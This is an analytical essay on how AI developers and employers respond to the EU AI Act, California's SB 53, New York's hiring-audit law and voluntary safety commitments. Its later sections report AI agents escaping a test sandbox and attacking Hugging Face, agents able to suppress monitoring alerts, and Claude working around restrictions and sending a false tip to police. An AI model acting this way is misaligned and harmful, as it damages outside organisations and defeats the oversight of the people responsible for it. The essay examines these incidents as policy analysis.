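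The case doesn't show that ignoring this law made employers less willing to follow others. Nobody surveyed their attitudes before July 2023 and again afterwards, and an employer that decided it was exempt may still consider itself law-abiding. Some companies also took the law seriously. One told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply. The law doesn't cover software vendors, but they had published five of the 19 audit reports that the researchers found in the first month. These voluntary audits probably also helped to sell the software.

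Researchers could use job advertisements to test whether ignoring the audit law makes employers less likely to follow other rules. Another city law has required advertisements to state salary ranges since November 2022, so the eight months before enforcement of the audit law began could serve as a baseline. If compliance with the salary rule then fell more among employers that posted no audits than among those that did, that would be evidence of such an effect.

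## The EU AI Act among model developers

Employers in New York could often escape the audit law by deciding that it didn't cover their software. Companies that sell well-known AI models in Europe can make that argument much less easily under the EU's AI Act, because a model that writes essays, translates and writes code is plainly general-purpose. For a year, they knew that the European Commission couldn't fine them. Their conduct in that year is some of the best evidence of how large developers treat a clear rule with no penalty.

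### Forms for models and labels for output

Besides the training-data summary, Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give usage information to companies that build on the model, and adopt a copyright policy, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain. The policy must respect opt-outs from data mining, which some publishers put in robots.txt. Outsiders can readily check only the summary, since providers can keep most of the other paperwork confidential.

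Volunteers who release free open-source models are exempt from some private paperwork, but they must still complete the same public form as Google. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The Commission published the form on 24 July 2025, nine days before providers had to start using it. It's a six-page Word document that asks about the model, the sources of its data, and how the provider handled opt-outs and illegal content. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, providers also have to list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of data they collected from each.

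Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that nobody was sure whether the 10% applied to each kind of content or to everything together. Suppose a developer collects text from 200,000 websites and video from 50,000 others. If it ranks each kind separately, it lists 20,000 text sites and 5,000 video sites. If it ranks them together by file size, video sites could fill all 25,000 places, leaving out every newspaper.

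A completed form can also help people sue the provider. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, will check whether providers filled in the form correctly but not whether they used a particular book or article. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the disclosures may expose providers to legal claims in other countries. New York employers had a similar reason to keep their bias audits private.

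Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and systems that generate text, images, audio or video to put machine-readable marks in their output. Anyone who publishes a deepfake has to disclose it. The law firm Reed Smith points out that nobody has to label material from before that date. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that the exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50.

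Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. A system released on 1 August had four months to comply, while one released on 3 August had to comply immediately. By mid-August, more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had joined a voluntary code on marking AI content, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It's too early to tell how many systems carry the marks.

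### Who published a summary

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 for every public summary of training content. They used search engines and chatbots, then read model pages, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They started with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries. They then found four through an index of European open-source models. They also found and graded a similar document from Microsoft that didn't mention the Act.

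They scored each document on up to 242 points. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can find and understand it.

| Publisher | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | 93% | 97% |
| SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | Bielik v3 | 88% | 71% |
| Bria AI | Bria 3.2 | 87% | 95% |
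| Hugging Face | SmolLM3 | 83% | 86% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's document left out whole sections. Where the form asks about data from the web, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The scores are one person's judgement, checked by a colleague, but the gap is obvious without them.

Blankvoort and colleagues, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), argue that if small teams can complete the form, wealthy companies can too. They suspect that the large developers were taking advantage of the year without fines. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company that has crawled much of the web has more to disclose and more people who might sue over it. Bria trained only on licensed data, which is quick to describe, and the Swiss team and Hugging Face reported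 no web crawling of their own. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that January that they were still working out what the rules required. Given the confusion over domains, that could be partly true, but they had known about the form for six months.

Before the fines began in August 2026, Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* counted published summaries for eleven models from seven providers, now including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were still missing. Maynard attributes this mostly to timing, since providers have until August 2027 to write summaries for models that were on sale before August 2025. That can't explain the absence of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Maynard calls the company's current flagship.

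By early December AIAL, the lab where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 80 summaries, up from five in January. Publication clearly increased, but the two searches differed, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much companies changed.

The missing documents are harder to excuse where a company had promised to publish them. Open Future points out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, including the summary. xAI signed only the part about safety and security. The AI Office at least knew what to expect from xAI, whereas the other companies' signatures were a poor guide to what they did in the first months.

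### Silence on Hugging Face

Far more publishers release models on Hugging Face than the AI Office usually corresponds with, and almost none of them mention the Act. In September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 1,012 of the roughly two million descriptive model pages there referred to it.

Developers who don't mention the Act aren't necessarily breaking it. Many of the models aren't general-purpose, some are old enough to have until 2027 to comply, and some publishers may have put their summary in a separate file or on their own website. The researchers also excluded pages in languages other than English. They still find the lack of mentions striking, because developers commonly report on compliance with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. But the GDPR had applied for more than eight years by then, while fines under Article 53 had been possible for a month.

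On nine pages, publishers claimed that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One reasoned that it couldn't claim certification because no authority existed to certify a model. Another argued from the Act's definitions, and a third relied on the computing threshold that appears only in a Commission guideline. Even if a model is outside Article 53, it can still fall under the labelling rules or the rules for high-risk uses.

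These nine publishers are poor evidence of contempt for the law, because someone who writes a legal argument on a model page has at least looked at what the Act might require. Publishers who don't care about the Act would more likely write nothing, which makes them indistinguishable from those who have never heard of it.

Users rarely police one another either. Of the 41 discussions found about the Act, 15 accused a publisher of breaking it. One user started ten of those 15, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three of them. Most of the site ignores the Act, but the publisher of two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, withdrew both, partly to get ahead of its requirements. The publisher's notice of the withdrawal was one of the more useful discussions.

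### Lawful ways around the Act

Developers who know the law well can also engage in what Yew and colleagues call "avoision", conduct that falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. It must obey the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and save money. They cite estimates that compliance with the Act can cost as much as €400,000 per system and add up to 17% to development costs, so the savings could justify some effort.

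A company might try to stay outside the Act altogether. For example, an insurer could run software outside the EU to score European applicants, then have an employee there make the formal decision. It could argue that only a human decision reached Europe, although people often follow a computer's advice without questioning it.

A developer might instead present itself as exempt. It could release a model's weights to qualify as open source but attach a restrictive licence or hold back information others need to use the model. It could also label commercial work as scientific research, much as Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from the international whaling rules.

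A third approach is to move into a category with lighter duties. The Act treats many uses in education as high-risk, so a company with a tutoring product would face demanding requirements. If it instead sells a general-purpose model that schools happen to use, it may face much lighter requirements, even if the pupils get the same lessons.

Yew and colleagues present these as hypotheses. They were writing in 2025, when few firms had yet needed to respond to the Act, and took many of their examples from other industries. Such conduct is also hard to document, because the company has broken no law and has no reason to explain its motives.

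Moving training abroad is the most relevant option for large developers. The copyright policy has to follow EU law, but Yew and colleagues call it an open question whether that law applies to training in another country. The question came up in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice on that case in November, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. He considered whether EU law applies to training abroad, but also concluded that the Hungarian court's questions about training were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. If the judges agree, they may leave the issue unresolved for some time.

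Avoision could weaken cooperation even though nobody has broken a rule. A firm that pays for full compliance has as much reason to feel foolish when a rival avoids it by relabelling the same product as when a rival cheats. Fining a cheat can reassure the honest firm, but the AI Office can't fine a company for relabelling within the law. Only a change to the rules, or a court ruling on what they mean, would help.

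### Late authorities and postponed deadlines

Most EU governments also appear to have missed a deadline. Each member state had to name a single contact point for the Act by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission that they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. Some governments may have chosen an authority and forgotten to report it, so this count has the same weakness as counts of missing summaries. Even so, a company with a question for its own country's regulator might not have known whom to contact.

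National authorities will handle much of the enforcement against high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or grades students. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

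The best argument for the delay is that the rules weren't ready to be followed. One rule will require some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission didn't ask for comments on a draft form for this assessment until November 2026, three months after the original deadline. If that deadline had stood, careful firms would have had to guess what the form would ask, and authorities that had barely been set up would have had to judge the results, so any fines would have looked arbitrary.

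The EU openly postponed its rule, whereas the American government left its AI Diffusion Rule on the books without enforcing it. Because the EU changed the date, nobody has to break the law while the authorities get ready, and developers don't learn that they can break it safely.

Firms that prepared early may see the delay differently. Suppose two companies sell hiring software, and each needs €400,000 of work to comply. One finishes in time for August 2026, and the other waits until December 2027. At 8% interest, the delay saves the second company about €43,000. If the requirements change in the meantime and a quarter of the early work becomes useless, the first company has also wasted €100,000. The interest alone would matter little to the first company. But its managers may remember that they took the deadline seriously, while their competitor didn't and correctly guessed that it would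 move.

The lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna warn companies not to treat the postponement as a relaxation of the rules. That is sensible legal advice, but a company that has seen one deadline postponed will probably take the next one less seriously.

The argument that the rule was unworkable is weaker for the training-data summary, which the 2026 amendment didn't delay. The think tank Bruegel thinks that developers can easily meet the Act's transparency and safety duties, and that advanced models can fill in the forms themselves. It objects to the copyright duties, including disclosing where training data came from, because they could leave developers with less data at a higher price. That makes disclosure costly, but developers can still complete the form. Developers that put off publishing the summary got much of the benefit of a postponement without one. Hugging Face, SpeakLeash and the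 Swiss team had already published theirs and gained nothing from the law for doing so.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now impose fines, demand documents, test models and order changes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. Days before enforcement began, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission was recruiting, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

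The AI Office sent its first formal letters, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks the letters show that it now expects the paperwork to be ready.

The AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that these included developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor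 use after release. Others got no letter because the Office was already talking to them closely.

Unlike New York's department, the AI Office wrote to companies because they had not filed their summaries. Developers that had filed could see, even before any fine, that the regulator had noticed who hadn't. The Office also opened a complaint tool for the public, a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and another for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may prove the most useful, since employees see more than customers do.

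The AI Office's handling of safety incidents was harder on companies that had volunteered information. Euronews reported in October that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations, including the July attack on Hugging Face. The Office sent the requests after finding that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all.

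A company in that position might conclude that volunteering documents only brings more questions. But if the Office accepted whatever companies chose to send, voluntary disclosure would soon become symbolic. Much depends on whether companies that volunteer information end up better off than those that don't, which outsiders can't yet tell.

The Commission's public tone has hardened. In September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to the German site KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming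 harder to monitor.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, campaign groups and researchers urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also write that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check these claims, for example about how much computing power providers used. Martino Lena (2026) adds in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers still partly define what counts as safe, and so help set the standard by which the Office judges them. A missing training-data summary is much easier to prove than a bad safety decision, which may tempt the Office to start with the paperwork.

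The Commission appears to have fined no one by early December 2026. That isn't surprising after four months, because a company that ignores a first request normally gets a second before it risks a fine for not answering. The Commission has presumably written since August to some of the companies whose summaries AIAL still counted as missing at that point.

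## California's frontier AI safety law and OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, while the European Commission was still sending letters, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over attacks by its AI agents on other organisations' computers. California already had a law written for frontier developers, but the front page of the complaint cites two older laws instead.

The newer law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first of its kind in the United States.

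### Developers write their own rules

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers also may not make misleading statements about their compliance, as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks.

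Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law firm Sidley notes that they are confidential, so outsiders can't see who has sent one.

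Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same state office, though not to the public, within 15 days. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the attorney general enforces the law, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would equal more than 1,500 of these penalties.

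SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. These employees can report violations or substantial dangers to public safety without retaliation. An engineer who maintains test servers and notices something odd may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

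The law, SB 53, is a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, then wrote SB 53, which requires neither. OpenAI opposed both bills.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. The report lists several questions California still has to settle, including how detailed the safety frameworks should be. By the time it came out, one of its writers had gone to work for the Office of Emergency Services, another for Anthropic, and one of its advisers for OpenAI. Few people know the subject well enough to check a developer's claims,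 and regulators have to compete with developers to hire them.

### The accusation of February 2026

The first public dispute over the law came within six weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's newly released coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

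OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy.

SB 53 doesn't specify which safeguards a coding model needs, so the dispute is over whether OpenAI met its duty to follow its own framework. The Midas Project's case depends on that framework requiring the safeguards at issue whenever a model poses high cybersecurity risk, with no further condition. If the group is right about the wording, OpenAI probably broke the law whether or not the model was dangerous.

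If OpenAI is right about the wording, the remaining question is whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI can't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks unaided.

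OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Even if they were, the framework does little to bind a company that can settle ambiguities in its own favour on the day of release.

Laws that make companies' own promises binding have the weakness of giving developers' lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break and easier for a watchdog to check. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, and pointed out that a developer may change its plan as needed. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewording the framework before the release.

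OpenAI has more than one such document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Its headings use the EU's term "systemic risk" and California's term "critical safety incident". But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used its Preparedness Framework when it announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anyone who accuses OpenAI of departing from its framework has to establish which document the law binds it to, and whether a rating under one counts as a tier under the other.

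The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones on AI safety, but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It appears to have taken no public action on the accusation in the ten months since. It may have found no violation, may still be looking, or may never have looked. Other developers can't tell which, so they have learned very little about how closely they must follow their own frameworks.

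### An attack the law didn't cover

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, for about two and a half days.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable in Europe.

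An official from the Office of Emergency Services confirmed at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Her doubt is reasonable because the public can't see whether companies comply with most of the law. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, but hardly anyone outside the company can check whether it follows it. If the Office of Emergency Services receives no incident reports, that could mean there were no reportable incidents or that companies didn't report them. New York's hiring law created the same uncertainty about hundreds of employers. SB 53 covers so few large developers that the state could ask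 each of them whether it complies.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also reported the request.

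OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow. It covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which fits the attack on Hugging Face. It wouldn't cover an attack on OpenAI's own systems, though California alleges that OpenAI's agents carried one out and gained administrator-level access. It also might not cover agents that take over a public website without touching anything confidential. The request may be sincere, but any company that expects new rules has a reason to propose ones it can accept.

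### Suing under older laws

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, attorneys general in other states wrote to the company, complaining that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California Attorney General Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. At the end of that month he served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, and his office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

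Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI that didn't depend on SB 53. In October 2025 he cleared the company's restructuring after it made concessions, including a promise to prioritise safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, which relayed a Politico story in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

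The lawsuit came about seven weeks after the subpoena. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta accused OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The 31-page complaint alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how carefully it tests, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community that a court can order someone to end. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

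The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, but doesn't cite SB 53 there or in its introduction. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the unfair competition law forbids "unlawful" business practices, among others, which lets a plaintiff sue under it for violations of almost any other law.

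The complaint's allegation that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies comes close to an SB 53 claim and resembles what the Midas Project alleged in February. But The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the state's list of violations as "deficient safety procedures, disregard for public safety", testing a dangerous product without oversight, and misleading statements. The state could have made all of those accusations before SB 53 existed.

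If the state does rely only on the older laws, the simplest explanation would be that SB 53's reporting duty excluded the incident, so a claim that OpenAI failed to report it would probably have lost. The older laws may also allow more effective remedies, since a court order to end a nuisance can change how a company tests its models, while a company of OpenAI's size can easily pay a $1 million penalty.

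The drawback would be that no court rules on what SB 53 means, so developers would still not know whether they can interpret an ambiguous framework in their own favour. Similarly, prosecutors closed the case against Phil Zimmermann in 1996 without settling whether posting encryption software online was an export.

Such a lawsuit could lead a developer to decide that obeying SB 53 isn't worth much, because a company can meet every requirement in it and still end up in court. Or the developer might decide that a narrow reporting threshold won't protect it, because the general duties not to deceive customers or endanger the public apply anyway. The second reaction seems more likely among companies with good lawyers, whose job is to avoid lawsuits of any kind.

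### What OpenAI handed over

In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told Boone that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would keep sharing information. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. No judge has ruled on the dispute yet. Companies often argue for months over a subpoena's scope, so seven weeks of thin answers don't prove bad faith.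 But if OpenAI mostly sent investigators what it had already published, it gave them very little new information.

Both accounts may be partly true, because OpenAI was open about some things and not others. It let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the attack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected something irregular in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. The public therefore learned a good deal about what the agents did but much less about what managers knew, which is what a prosecutor needs to know.

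OpenAI was also asking legislators for a stricter law in the same months. Internal emails might provide evidence for a lawsuit, while a proposal to amend SB 53 does not, so a developer's friendliness towards lawmakers is a poor guide to how it will treat an investigator.

### Whether openness paid

Some of the state's strongest evidence came from OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In his public statement, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

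A company that reads this could decide to publish less, because disclosure can raise the risk of legal action, as it did for young men who wrote in to say they hadn't registered for the draft. But OpenAI's openness was limited. According to the complaint, the company says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. In September Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which hadn't been public before. The state is also suing over what it says OpenAI withheld and misrepresented, so it isn't only punishing candour.

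Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the summer that their AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

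In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That complaint is a reason to disclose sooner rather than not at all. The European Commission sent questions to both Anthropic and OpenAI. California appears not to have sued Anthropic by early December.

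Anthropic received complaints and questions for its disclosures, while OpenAI received those and a lawsuit. This doesn't show that full disclosure protects a company, because the incidents differed too much. A false tip did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, and there are only two companies to compare.

Suppose the next developer discovers an incident that SB 53 doesn't cover. In this invented example, disclosing it would cost $10 million in lawyers, official questions and lost customers. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that a journalist or a victim will find out. Silence then has a lower expected cost unless exposure would cost more than $50 million. If the chance of exposure rises to 50%, that threshold falls to $20 million.

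A regulator can change this calculation by making disclosure less risky, for example with a safe harbour, or by making concealment riskier. California's lawsuit makes concealment somewhat riskier by treating alleged concealment as part of the wrong. But it may also discourage disclosure, because other companies have now seen the kind of number they might have volunteered appear in an attorney general's press statement. A legal duty to report every such incident would work better than either measure. Developers would no longer decide whether to disclose, and their reports would attract less attention if competitors were filing them too.

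### Whether California singled OpenAI out

Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures support his point about the problem. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from at least eight states over its chatbot, so it may well feel targeted.

There has been too little enforcement of SB 53 to judge whether it is selective. The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI appears to be the only prominent one so far, and California has announced no penalties under the law. Selective enforcement is a more serious question for older laws, which the state has used to sue one of three companies that disclosed similar incidents.

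The state could give reasons for choosing OpenAI. OpenAI's agents attacked another company for more than two days, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks beforehand, misled the public about its safeguards and resisted subpoenas. If those allegations are true, its conduct was probably worse than its competitors'. In the draft-registration case, the Supreme Court required proof of a discriminatory purpose, and suing the company behind the best-known incident is far from proof of one.

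But the number of incidents is weak evidence that OpenAI is worse than Anthropic or Meta. OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times by its own count, and neither of the others has given outsiders a comparable figure. Companies that monitor their agents more closely will also find more incidents, so a high count can result from close monitoring as well as careless testing.

California could largely answer the charge of selective enforcement by asking Anthropic, Meta and Google for the same incident count, using the same period and definition. If they reported similar numbers, the state would have to explain why it sued only OpenAI or sue the others too. If it doesn't ask them, they will have a reason not to count their own incidents carefully.

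## Voluntary safety commitments when competitors break theirs

Much of what California now requires of large AI developers began as voluntary promises. How companies treat such promises is a direct test of conditional cooperation.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. These included attacking their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), sharing what they learned about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what their models can do. Eight more companies signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

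The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company whose new model just caught up with its competitors' had promised nothing about that model. The September text instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it couldn't keep below that level. The commitments included no exception for what competitors might do. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but most risk management remained voluntary.

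### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found public evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

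The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no images or sound also got the points. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other numbers, since three companies each earned two-thirds of the points and the rest earned less.

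A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise to protect its model weights. Companies hadn't promised to describe their protections, and a detailed description could help thieves. This is null compliance with a voluntary commitment rather than a law. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

Vague wording made other promises almost impossible to break. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies would want to advertise anyway. A developer looking at its competitors in 2024 could therefore see that they had published little evidence on many promises, but not which promises they had broken.

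### What the safety frameworks promise

Each company wrote its own framework, so the frameworks should have been clearer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 of them for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

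A framework that matched the best score any company earned on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Measures to reduce risk | 54% | 21% |
| Finding risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could most easily copy older industries. For example, seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Auditing doesn't depend on any unsolved problem in AI, so the youth of the field is a weak excuse for leaving it out, though a better one for the low scores on analysing risks.

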